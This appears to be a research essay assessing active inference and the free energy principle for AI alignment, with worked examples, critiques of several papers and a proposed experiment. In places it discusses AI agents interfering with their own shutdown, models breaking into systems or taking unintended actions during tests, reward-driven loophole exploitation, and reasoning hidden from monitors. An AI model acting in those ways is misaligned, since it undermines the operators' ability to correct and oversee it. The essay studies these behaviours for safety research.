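| The spring sticks, so the thermostat switches one degree late each way | Swings between 19 and 21 degrees every 90 minutes |
| Thermostats set to 18 and 21 must both call for heat (AND) | Stays near 18 |
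| Either of the same two thermostats can call for heat (OR) | Stays near 21 |
| The heater can switch on only once an hour | Settles into a swing between about 18.7 and 20 |

The last answer requires one more step. In a steady cycle, the room must gain as much heat while the heater is on as it loses while the heater is off, so the heater runs for 20 minutes in each hour and the room cools by 1.3 degrees in the other 40.

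In the active inference version, the thermostat "predicts" 20 degrees, and its free energy grows with the square of the gap between 20 and the actual temperature. Heating a cold room reduces the gap. This gives the right behaviour for a plain thermostat, but it can mislead when there is a gate. Someone might treat the two thermostats as equally precise predictions of 18 and 21 degrees and combine them into 19.5, which is wrong for both gates. A careful modeller would include the gate and get the right answer, but they would first have to work out what the gate does, which already answers the question.

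Active inference has more to offer when the sensors are unreliable. If one thermometer has a typical error of 1 degree and reads 19, and another has a typical error of 2 degrees and reads 21.5, weighting the readings by precision gives an estimate of 19.5. But control engineers have made such estimates with the Kalman filter since the 1960s, so a fair rival to active inference has to include it.

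Byrnes also says that active inference would not have helped when he designed an unusually complicated controller with several interacting loops. None of the engineers he worked with mentioned it as a useful way to think about control systems. That they didn't is weak evidence, because engineers tend to use what they learned as students, and few courses teach active inference.

### Turning the quiz into an experiment

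Byrnes offers his expectation as a bet that other people could settle. Sixty engineering students new to both subjects would be randomly assigned to three days of lessons in either control theory, including the Kalman filter, or active inference. An enthusiast for each approach would teach it. All the students would then have two hours to solve twelve problems, and simulations would determine the correct answers.

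Four problems would resemble Byrnes's. Four would involve noisy sensors or hidden causes, which should suit active inference. The last four would be about predicting what a small trained agent will do, for example if someone moves its goal or blocks one of its sensors. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of 1.5 points between the groups would be 2.9 standard errors, so the experiment could detect a fairly modest advantage.

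The problems about the trained agent matter most for alignment. If the active inference group did worse on the thermostat problems but better on the agent problems, Byrnes would win his bet, but alignment researchers should still learn the theory.

### When nobody knows the design

Leventov would expect something like that result. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, he argues that control theory becomes a very incomplete guide when we move from systems people design to systems that grow or learn, such as brains and transformers. He still thinks AI safety researchers neglect control theory, but he thinks a general vocabulary matters most when nobody knows what design future AI will have.

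Such a vocabulary would be valuable if it let researchers apply results from one system to later ones. Suppose a researcher discovers the conditions under which agents resist correction. The result may be useless for the next design if they can state those conditions only in terms of one network's layers, but it may carry over if they can state them in terms of beliefs and preferences.

But decision theory already uses probabilities to describe what an agent believes and utilities to describe what it wants. A commenter asked Leventov why a goal should not be a utility function. He replied that an agent has only its observations to apply such a function to, that real goals are almost never sharp, and that active inference can recover expected utility anyway. But a utility function can apply to observations, and it can rank outcomes by degree. His reply shows that active inference can express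 what decision theory can, but it does not yet give a reason to switch.

Leventov also calls active inference, in its current form, "already doomed" as a general theory of agency, because it assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one coherent probability distribution, and he thinks most agents cannot. A chatbot might give a claim a probability of 0.7 when a question is phrased one way, and its opposite 0.6 when it is phrased another. He expects the theory to remain useful, as Newtonian mechanics has. But the assumption is weakest for systems that behave differently in different contexts, and alignment researchers worry especially about those systems.

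### Wanting and expecting

In December 2024, Byrnes added another objection, that people can want something without expecting it or expect it without wanting it. He thinks this obvious fact is deeply incompatible with the foundations of active inference.

The difference between what an AI agent predicts and what it wants matters a great deal for alignment. Suppose researchers find that an agent internally assigns a probability of 0.9 to its operators shutting it down tomorrow. This could be a harmless forecast. To know whether the agent will interfere with the shutdown, the researchers also need to know what it wants.

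Active inference represents both what an agent expects and what it prefers as probability distributions, which its proponents call beliefs. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes a version that keeps the two separate. One distribution gives the states the agent expects if it follows a certain plan. The other, the preference distribution, gives the states it is supposed to reach, whatever the plan. The agent scores a plan partly by the KL divergence between the two distributions, which active inference researchers call risk.

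Two agents could both expect a shutdown with probability 0.9 if they do nothing and 0.2 if they interfere, and differ only in the probability their preferences assign to shutdown.

| Preferred probability of shutdown | Risk of doing nothing | Risk of interfering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.36 |

On this score, the first agent interferes and the second does not, although their forecasts are identical. This version of active inference can therefore distinguish wanting from expecting, so Byrnes's objection does not refute it. Leventov likewise uses "belief" as a purely technical term for a probability distribution, so calling a goal a belief about the future doesn't have to mean that the agent thinks it will come true.

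The objection is stronger against versions in which the model that makes the forecasts also contains the goal, as with Kulveit's tea drinker, who predicts holding a cup and then picks one up to make the prediction true. Such agents should be too optimistic, and the proposed experiment with coins and keys would test whether they are. A defender who answers Byrnes by keeping the two distributions separate can no longer count that optimism as evidence for active inference.

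The separate version also does not solve a central problem of alignment. Somebody still has to write the preference distribution, which Torresan and his colleagues say effectively corresponds to designing a reward function. A designer who forgets to include a preference against lying will have the same trouble as one who forgets to penalise lying in a reward function.

### AXIOM against DreamerV3

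The best evidence that active inference improves designs may come from game-playing agents. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent of that name, developed by researchers at the company VERSES and several universities. The agent divides each image into objects and learns a small set of ways they move, such as falling or bouncing, and what happens when they meet. It predicts the results of possible plans and picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

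Its developers compared it with two reinforcement learning agents: DreamerV3, which also learns a model of its world, and BBF, which does not. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten simple games. The table shows average total rewards for three of the games. The last column adds up the averages for all ten, which is crude because the games have different scoring scales.

| Agent | Cross | Gold | Hunt | All ten games |
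|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | −68 | 190 | 206 | 712 |
| AXIOM without information gain | −7 | 207 | 216 | 849 |
| AXIOM without merging | −34 | 45 | 48 | 371 |
| DreamerV3 | −27 | −21 | 6 | 21 |
| BBF | −48 | −26 | 4 | 15 |

AXIOM beat DreamerV3 in seven games, tied in one and lost in two. Its average was clearly below DreamerV3's in Cross and below BBF's in Drive, although the developers write that it did at least as well as both in every game. AXIOM was also much smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. At the reported speeds, 10,000 steps would take AXIOM between 45 and 92 minutes, DreamerV3 nearly three hours and BBF about 23 minutes.

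These are impressive results for such a small model, but the developers also created the benchmark. They designed the games around single-coloured objects that move smoothly and occasionally collide, and built assumptions about such objects into AXIOM. DreamerV3 and BBF had to learn from pixels that there were objects. The developers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand and that AXIOM has yet to play more complex games, such as Atari games or *Minecraft*.

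The variants of AXIOM help show which parts of the design mattered. Scores in Gold and Hunt collapsed without merging, which combines similar events into a general rule, for example that missing the ball loses points wherever it lands. The information-gain term is the part of the planner most characteristic of active inference, yet the agent had a higher average score without it in eight of the ten games. Many of these differences were small, but the one in Cross was large. The developers explain that the term can draw the agent to places where it learns a lot but loses points. Exploration might improve scores over a longer run, but the experiment did not test that.

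Much of AXIOM's design therefore seems to have come from active inference, but its success doesn't seem to depend on the theory. An agent that plans for reward using a learned model is a familiar kind of reinforcement learner, and the version of AXIOM without information gain is close to that. The obvious next experiment is to give a reinforcement learner AXIOM's model of objects and see whether AXIOM still has any advantage.

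Another attraction of AXIOM for alignment researchers is that they can read parts of its model directly, for example by plotting where on the screen it predicts rewards and punishments. This is useful, but it comes from representing the world as a short list of objects, which a reinforcement learner could also do. Keeping such a list short and readable may be much harder in a world messier than these games.

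### Three additions to a router

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The router usually uses only the current token to choose them. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (Wong, 2026) makes three additions taken from the free energy principle (FEP). The router keeps a fading memory of earlier tokens, gives more weight to experts that have recently been accurate (precision), and predicts the next token's representation and uses it to choose an expert (anticipation).

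In the main experiment, each sequence had six tokens from one domain followed by six from another. The router had to choose the right expert for the *next* token, so just before the switch it had to predict a change that the current token did not indicate. Wong tested every combination of the three additions.

| Additions | Probability given to the right expert just before the switch |
|---|---|
| None | 0.006 |
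| Memory | 0.301 |
| Precision | 0.006 |
| Anticipation | 0.006 |
| Memory and precision | 0.299 |
| Memory and anticipation | 0.748 |
| Precision and anticipation | 0.006 |
| All three | 0.744 |

Anticipation had no effect by itself because the sixth token looks just like the five before it. With memory, the router could detect that it had been in the first domain for a while. This result clearly shows how the two additions work together, and Wong deserves credit for publishing the whole table, including the rows where precision adds nothing.

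However, the switch always came after the sixth token, so the memory could simply have counted tokens. A router given just each token's position might have done as well, but Wong did not include one. If the domain had instead changed with a probability of one in six after every token, no memory could have predicted the change, and a well-calibrated router would have given the new expert a probability of only about 0.17 just before a switch. Real text is somewhere in between, since topics rarely change on a fixed schedule but a concluding sentence often signals a new one.

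Wong also trained small language models on sequences of 64 letters that always switched alphabets halfway. Memory reduced the loss at the switch from 6.56 bits to 4.01. Adding anticipation made the routing more reliable but did not reduce the loss further (4.19 bits). In a separate task, where one expert suddenly became unreliable and another became accurate, precision cut the final error from 0.154 to 0.073. Wong has not tested a task that should need all three.

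The paper describes the additions as "inspired by — not strictly derived from" the FEP, and other researchers had already built routers with memory without using the FEP. One group passed information from layer to layer, and another treated expert selection as a control problem with a penalty for switching experts. So the FEP was not necessary for the general idea. It may have helped Wong think of combining memory with anticipation, and it is reasonable for Wong to conclude that the FEP is a productive source of design ideas. But one success doesn't show that it is more productive than a textbook on recurrent networks or control, and to find out, somebody would have to count the failures as well.

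### Safety proposals built on active inference

Two August 2025 papers by Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, go further and propose active inference as a basis for safe AI. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) describes a hierarchy of agents that run on language models and write their beliefs and preferences in ordinary language. Preferences pass down the hierarchy from human values at the top. Markov blankets separate the agents, and Wen says this structure provides "compositional safety guarantees" because an error cannot spread beyond an agent's blanket unless a higher-level agent approves.

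A Markov blanket cannot stop an agent's false reports from reaching other agents, because the agent's messages are part of its blanket. The protection comes from the higher-level agent that checks the reports, and it depends on how many errors that agent catches. If the lower agent makes an error in one report out of 100 and the checker misses one error in ten, ten errors will get through in every 10,000 reports. Wen also suggests that several agents could check important decisions. Two such checkers would let through one error in 100 if they missed errors independently, but two copies of the same language model may well miss the same ones.

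Wen's other safeguard is that people can read the agents' beliefs. This works only if the agents' written beliefs match what determines their actions. Wen concedes that studies of how language models work challenge this assumption, and more recent evidence casts further doubt on it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A safety method that depends on reading what models write may therefore become less reliable as models improve.

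The other paper, *The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025), argues that minimising free energy could replace the constant work of designing reward functions. Its main example is an automated laboratory assistant that detects a sample turning acidic, evaluates three plans, and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy.

| Plan | Expected free energy |
|---|---|
| Measure the acidity, then neutralise it carefully | 0.2 |
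| Ask a human | 0.4 |
| Add a strong base immediately | 0.6 |

The assistant makes a sensible choice, but the numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven. Wen's reinforcement learner is told only to finish the assay efficiently, while the active inference agent also has preferences for avoiding spills and protecting the enzymes. The reinforcement learner might make the same choice if it were given those preferences as rewards. Acting alone also scores better than asking a human. This may be right for a mildly acidic sample, but people would want to be sure that the assistant asks when the stakes are higher.

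Neither paper tests its proposal. Wen calls one paper's predictions hypothetical and describes the other paper as conceptual, and suggests measuring how well such agents accept correction and how far their preferences drift. These tests would be useful, and they should compare two agents that use the same language model and the same written preferences, with only one choosing plans by expected free energy. If both agents cause the same number of accidents, active inference has added nothing to safety.

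Some of the theory's terms can make an untested system sound safe. Wen describes the drive to minimise surprise as a natural form of risk aversion and says that it promotes corrigibility (accepting correction). But an agent can also avoid surprise by preventing people from correcting it. The agent that preferred to keep running did this when it interfered with its shutdown. Wen expects agents of this kind to develop forms of self-preservation, and proposes that researchers watch for survival strategies among agents that are due for replacement.

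The term "risk" is equally misleading. Torresan and colleagues trained active inference agents to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves. Agents that knew only the final goal came to rate some failing plans above successful ones, partly because the failing plans had low "risk".

For example, suppose the preference distribution gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each other square 0.01, and the agent adds up the risk after every move. A plan that is certain to succeed spends three moves on other squares, at a risk of 4.61 each, and then reaches the goal, for a total of 13.9. The total is only 7.6 for a plan so unfamiliar that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be on any square after each move. In this technical sense, the agent takes less risk by doing something it doesn't understand. A planner that used the logarithms of the same preferences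 as rewards would choose the plan that works.

In the experiment, other parts of the method partly compensated for the problem, and at least 60% of these agents still reached the goal in most episodes. Giving agents firm intermediate goals avoided it. But a safety reviewer who read that an agent "minimises risk" could easily think the formula does the opposite of what it actually does.

### What else the time could buy

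Working on a unifying theory takes time away from other research, and the alternatives have improved. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes finding out why a model misbehaved and monitoring its internal activity for problems that don't appear in its written output. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

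Neither team was working on the FEP, so the teams weren't judging it when they made these decisions. But fully explaining a particular network is much closer to daily safety work than applying a principle that also covers bacteria. If the teams best placed to pursue such explanations now prefer more immediate work, the case for using a unifying theory has to be stronger still. Even Maxwell Ramstead, one of the FEP's leading proponents, wrote in the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) that the principle can be extremely useful but in some respects "has yet to live up to the hype".

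The best argument for working on general theories of agency is that somebody should prepare for AI systems unlike today's, and that this work will look unproductive until such systems arrive. Anthropic's team has kept some basic research on how models think and generalise. A field with hundreds of researchers can spare a few to work on general theories, even if most would do more good elsewhere.

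An individual researcher can roughly estimate whether a theory project is worth more than other work. Suppose a six-month monitoring project has a 40% chance of success, and success is worth 1. Success in a theory project of the same length would be worth 10. The researcher thinks there is a one in five chance that the theory is promising. If it is, the project has a 10% chance of success, and otherwise 1%. The theory project is then worth 0.28 on average and the monitoring project 0.4, so monitoring is the better choice.

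But suppose a two-week trial could show whether the theory is promising. The researcher could then continue with a promising theory and otherwise switch to monitoring. Even after subtracting the two weeks, this plan is worth about 0.48, more than either project alone. The researcher could test the theory on a network whose behaviour a colleague has already explained, without seeing the explanation. The researcher would use the theory to predict what happens when the colleague changes part of the network, and someone else would try to predict the same results without it. If the theory's predictions are no better after two weeks, the researcher should switch to monitoring.

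## A full assessment: are language models active inference agents?

In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues argued that language models already came close to being active inference agents, and forecast what might happen if they came closer. The forecast is specific enough to test, and it matters for alignment because it describes a motive that no developer would have given a model on purpose.

### The 2023 argument

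A language model in training adjusts its predictions to reduce error, as a brain does according to active inference, so Kulveit and colleagues compare training on web text to perception. They argue that every word the model writes to a user is a small action, although the model, unlike a brain, seems unable to act. Their reason is that people post its text on websites, carry out its plans, connect it to other software and pick up ideas from it. Some of the effects end up in the text that later models learn from.

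What language models lacked was a fast loop from action back to perception. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once. But developers trained a new model only about once a year, and little of what the old one had done reached the new one's training text. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to tighten the loop:

1. New models learn from web text that earlier models wrote.
2. Developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users.
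3. A model keeps learning from users' replies as they arrive.

A model that searches the web, or earns rewards during training, has only a minimal version of the loop, because what it does after release still doesn't change any model's weights.

They expected developers to close the loop for commercial reasons. They wrote that active inference predicts models will then become more agent-like and learn to change the world to match their predictions. In their conclusion, they say more cautiously that tighter loops "could" lead to such a drive, but add that it would arise "without intentional effort to make the models more agent-like".

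### The forum version

A 2026 web forum post gave the argument a different form. An active inference agent can lower its free energy by changing its model or by changing its surroundings. The post argues that because a language model's weights stay fixed during a session, the first option is mostly closed and the model has to rely on action. An agent that runs into a restriction should therefore look for a way around it more often than an animal would. The post predicts that agents with more tools and longer contexts will do more things that nobody asked for.

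This argument confuses learning with inference. An active inference agent constantly revises its beliefs about the current situation without changing its model's parameters. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny treats learning and inference as separate calculations. A language model with fixed weights can still revise its beliefs, because its internal activity changes with every new line of input.

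Even an agent that really could not revise its beliefs would not necessarily act more, because the effect of a fixed belief depends on what the belief is. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) explains that better beliefs bring free energy closer to surprise, while action can change surprise itself. In the wet-ground example, mopping the ground dry lowers free energy by 0.32 for a person who updates their belief in rain to fit what they see. For someone stuck at the prior belief of 0.2, mopping lowers it by only 0.24, so this person has less reason to act. Someone stuck at a belief of zero has more reason to act, because mopping lowers it by 0.85.

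The post also offers a simpler mechanism that does not need active inference. A language model continues the text in its context, and if the context is full of information it could use, the likeliest continuation is to use it. (Other researchers have been equally frank about how little the theory adds. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) states that active inference is "not load-bearing" for its results, because any program that keeps explicit probabilities would have given the same ones.)

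There is evidence against the simpler mechanism too. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete and deliberately obvious solutions in the environments of agents working on standard tests. In one test of everyday jobs such as managing emails, the help text mentioned a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". An open-weight model from OpenAI saw this text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. In another test, of command-line work, three models found the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37 to 50%.

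So agents often fail to act on usable information in their context. Giving them an extra file-editing tool also made them less likely to use a solution they had found. Some agents may have ignored the solutions because using one looked like cheating. Using a solution is also different from getting round a restriction, and the models were weaker than the best models of late 2026. Even so, the results are the opposite of what the forum post would lead us to expect.

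LLM agents look for information when they expect to need it. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), they scanned and measured a simulated world early on, then moved towards their goal. An active inference agent would do that, but so would any competent planner.

The forum post and the 2023 paper also give conflicting explanations of what produces the drive. According to the paper, it appears when models start to learn from the results of their actions, but the post attributes it to their inability to learn this way. Anyone who accepts both explanations can therefore account for a restless agent whether or not it learns.

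### What the claim forbids

The 2023 paper makes two claims that should be assessed separately. One is that language models resemble active inference agents. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* lists three marks of such an agent: it encodes both beliefs and preferences as probability distributions, acts on predictions instead of immediate perceptions, and treats perceiving and acting as a single inference problem. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, but pretraining gives it no obvious reason to have a distribution over outcomes it prefers.

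Language models do resemble active inference agents, but the resemblance rules out few other theories, because any network that learns to predict text has a generative model and reduces its prediction error. Kulveit and colleagues count the rich world models inside language models as a success for active inference. These world models are good evidence against the view that predicting text could never produce them, but they don't favor active inference over other theories of learning, since knowing about the world helps any predictor.

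The other claim, that closing the loop produces a drive, is a process theory. Kulveit told Filan that an active inference system without preferences would, by default, explore a little and then try to make its environment more predictable. He also agreed that a language model fresh from pretraining has no real equivalent of an animal's fixed priors. Together these remarks make the forecast testable to some extent, because it is wrong if the loop is closed and the model never gives up anything for a more predictable environment. A defender could avoid this result by crediting the model with new preferences after seeing what it did, so the claim has to include the default of seeking predictability.

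The claim also depends on what counts as the agent. In the 2023 paper, it is a family of successive models, each similar enough to the last to identify with it, while in the forum post it is one model in one session.

The least certain part of the forecast is how the drive would get into the weights. Suppose people write "data is" 40% of the time and "data are" the rest, while a model writes "data is" 60% of the time. If the model writes half of next year's text, "data is" will make up 50% of it, and a new model trained on this text will learn that pattern. The world has moved towards the old model's predictions, but this is only drift, because the old model sacrificed nothing to cause it and training did not reward it for writing text that its successor could easily predict.

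A language model would develop a drive to make its input predictable only if some process favoured models that did so. Developers could create such a process by accident. Suppose a company tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps whichever best predicts its users' replies. A version that steered people into short, standard answers would have an advantage, and repeated selection could strengthen that tendency. The risk comes from how the company selects versions, so the company can avoid it without deciding whether active inference is true.

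### How the forecast has done

Models now act through tools, and some have done things nobody intended. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on real websites.

| Part of the forecast | Position in December 2026 | Other explanation |
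|---|---|---|
| Developers will tighten the loop | Right for tools and training environments, which the paper counts as a minimal version | Useful agents make money |
| Models will become more agent-like | Right | Developers trained them to be |
| Models will become more aware of themselves | Hard to score, because the paper set no measure | Training text now describes language models |
| Models will change the world to reduce prediction error | Untested | None needed yet |

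Kulveit and colleagues deserve credit for the first two rows, since many people in 2023 still thought of language models as passive. But their most distinctive prediction was that agency would arise without intentional effort. Developers have worked hard to make models agentic, so their success does not show whether agency would have arisen without that work.

The third row has a similar problem. Kulveit mentioned to Filan that other companies' models often called themselves ChatGPT, which is what we would expect if they had inferred what they were from training text about language models. A model that merely copied the most common answer to "What are you?" would also call itself ChatGPT.

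The last part of the forecast was about models whose behaviour after release feeds back into training. Tool use within a session does not meet that condition, so it would be unfair to call this part a failure.

### Why the incidents are weak evidence

The rival account of the incidents is that training on tasks rewards whatever gets the task done. According to *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models rewarded this way can learn to exploit loopholes, and these strategies sometimes carry over to other tasks. Anthropic's September assessment fits this account because it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercises they were given.

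Task training does not fully explain the incidents. Anthropic also found that its models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and it could not identify a single cause. The tendency did not grow during reinforcement learning, but adding training environments aimed at alignment reduced it, which at least shows that the choice of training environments affects it.

A rough calculation shows how little the incidents say about the drive. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 10% to the claim that closing the loop produces a drive for predictability. If the claim is true, they would expect unintended actions like these with a probability of 0.8. If it is false, task training makes them nearly as likely, at 0.7. After the incidents, the probability of the claim should be

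0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.11

Ten independent incidents would raise it to 30%. But incidents from one company's models are far from independent, and all four in the September assessment happened in tests built by the same partner.

A result with a probability of 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false would raise the claim's probability much further, from 10% to 44%. To get such a result, researchers need a situation in which making the surroundings predictable reduces the agent's reward. In the incidents, breaking into a system helped with the task, so they don't show whether the agent was seeking predictability or reward.

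*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar difficulty. It cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a game, and learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Running to the right and looking for the coin were indistinguishable until somebody moved the coin.

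### A test with a lever

An agent sorts parcels in a simulated sorting office, in blocks of 20 turns, and earns a point for each parcel it sorts correctly. After every turn, a screen shows one of sixteen symbols unrelated to the parcels. Before a block starts, the agent can give up some of its points to pull a lever that changes how the screen will behave during that block. The task and the reward for each parcel are always the same.

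| What the lever does to the screen | Drive for predictability | Task reward only | Taste for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols become a repeating cycle | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Random symbols become different random symbols | Does not pay | Does not pay | May pay |
| A repeating cycle becomes random symbols | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |

The main measure is how often the agent pays in the first row minus how often it pays in the second. An agent that tends to pull levers regardless of the row would pay equally often in both and score zero. The cycle uses all sixteen symbols, rather than a blank or frozen screen, because an agent that preferred either of those might just be avoiding distraction.

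The measure should cover the environment's responses, not the agent's own words. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) makes this point about curiosity in language-model agents. An agent that wrote the same sentence every turn would make its own text easy to predict but would leave the screen as random as before.

Researchers would train four groups of 20 copies of a small open model. All the copies would learn the task from the same rewards.

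- **Loop:** the copies keep learning to predict the replies that follow their own actions.
- **Borrowed:** the copies keep learning to predict replies too, but from another copy's games, so their own choices never affect what they learn from.
- **Frozen:** the weights stop changing once the copies have mastered the task.
- **Built-in drive:** the copies get an extra reward when the screen is predictable.

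One experiment can test both the 2023 argument and the forum version. The 2023 argument implies that the loop group will pay more often than the borrowed group, and the forum version implies that the frozen group will pay more often than the loop group.

The last group checks that the test can detect a drive when there is one. Berseth, Geng and colleagues showed how to build such a drive in *SMiRL* (2019). They rewarded agents with the logarithm of each state's probability, which is higher for states like those the agents had already seen. Without any reward for winning, the agents learned to clear rows in *Tetris*, where new blocks keep arriving and a neglected board soon becomes a mess. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added this reward to an ordinary one, with a weight α that sets how much predictability counts.

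Berseth and colleagues scored a state by how common it had been, so a cycle through sixteen symbols would score no better than random symbols. The extra reward here should instead be α times the logarithm of the symbol's probability *given the symbols before it*. Each random symbol then has a surprise of ln 16, or 2.77, and each symbol in a familiar cycle has almost none. Twenty predictable screens therefore produce about 55 fewer units of surprise than twenty random ones. With α at 0.05, that difference is worth 2.8 points, so the agent should give up 2 points for the lever but not 4. By varying the number of points the agent must give up, researchers could measure how strong a drive is as well as whether it exists.

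Some known habits of language models could look like a drive for predictability. In games where players repeatedly choose between options with uncertain payoffs, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models stick to one option even when neither is better. Half the blocks should therefore start with the lever already pulled, and the agent should have to pay to release it. An agent that never touches the lever would then get a cycle in half the blocks and random symbols in the other half. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested almost always preferred a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds. To keep this preference from affecting the result, the instructions should state that all sixteen random symbols are equally likely.

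The random screen might also make parcels harder to sort, in which case giving up points for a quiet one would be a sensible way to earn more overall. To rule this out, researchers should lock the lever for some blocks and check that the copies score equally well with either screen.

Finally, a copy might pull the lever because it thinks the testers want it to. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to check for this by fine-tuning a model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Some copies could be trained on documents in which the testers like a calm screen, and others on documents in which they dislike one. If how often the copies pull the lever follows these beliefs, they are seeking the testers' approval.

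### What would count against the claim

The test of the 2023 claim compares the loop and borrowed groups. Suppose the rate of paying varies between copies with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With 20 copies in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.9 points. A defender who expects a true difference of 10 points can then agree to the terms in the table before the experiment starts.

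| Difference | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points or more | 0.7 | 0.1 | 44% |
| 3 to 6 points | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Below 3 points | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3% |

A small difference would count against the claim only if the group with the built-in drive paid as expected. If that group did not pay either, the copies probably did not understand the lever.

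A defender could fairly object that surprise depends on what the agent prefers. In *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an agent keeps its surprise low by steering towards preferred states. A copy that has learned to prefer a high score would find losing points surprising, so it might refuse to give up points for the lever even if active inference describes it well. This is a good reason to include some blocks where using the lever loses no points. But if the defender says that preferences for the task always outweigh predictability, active inference predicts the same behaviour as reinforcement learning and no longer predicts a separate drive for predictability.

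The objection about timing is harder to answer. Kulveit told Filan that a language model gets most of its deep models of the world from pretraining, where there is no loop between its actions and what it sees next, and that it may be difficult to learn about cause and effect properly afterwards. On this view, a few weeks of learning from its own actions might be too short and come too late. Researchers could respond by training very small networks with that loop from the beginning. If those showed no drive either, a defender would have to say how large a network or how long a loop the forecast requires.

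A third objection is that the drive might be towards a familiar world rather than a predictable one. Kulveit suggested that a pretrained model might move reality slightly closer to what it had learned in training. Researchers could test this with a lever that selects between two equally regular cycles, only one of which the copies saw often during training.

### What to run and what to leave alone

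The easiest part of the test is worth running now. A small team could put existing agents with fixed weights in the sorting office, along with a group that has the built-in drive. Within weeks, this would show whether the measure works and whether ordinary agents already give something up for predictability. If the measure works, the comparison between the loop and borrowed groups should come next. That comparison matters most to developers who plan to let released models keep learning from users, because the 2023 forecast was about that condition.

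Until there is a result, nobody should base a safety measure on the claim. A developer who believes the forum version might let agents update their weights during a session, hoping they would then accept restrictions more easily. The 2023 argument implies that this could make matters worse, and there is no good evidence for either prediction. Monitors that look for predictability-seeking would also be premature, since nobody has yet observed that behavior.

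Other precautions make sense whichever account is right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a testing environment and blocks the action before it runs. The classifier works the same way whether escaping would help the model finish its task or make the world more predictable. Developers can also fix training tasks that reward getting around obstacles, and avoid choosing between models by how well they predict their users.

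A difference of 6 points or more would justify repeating the experiment in a second laboratory with a different model. If the second result agreed with the first and was independent of it, the illustrative 10% would rise to 84%. A model should then have to pass the lever test before its developer lets it learn from its users.
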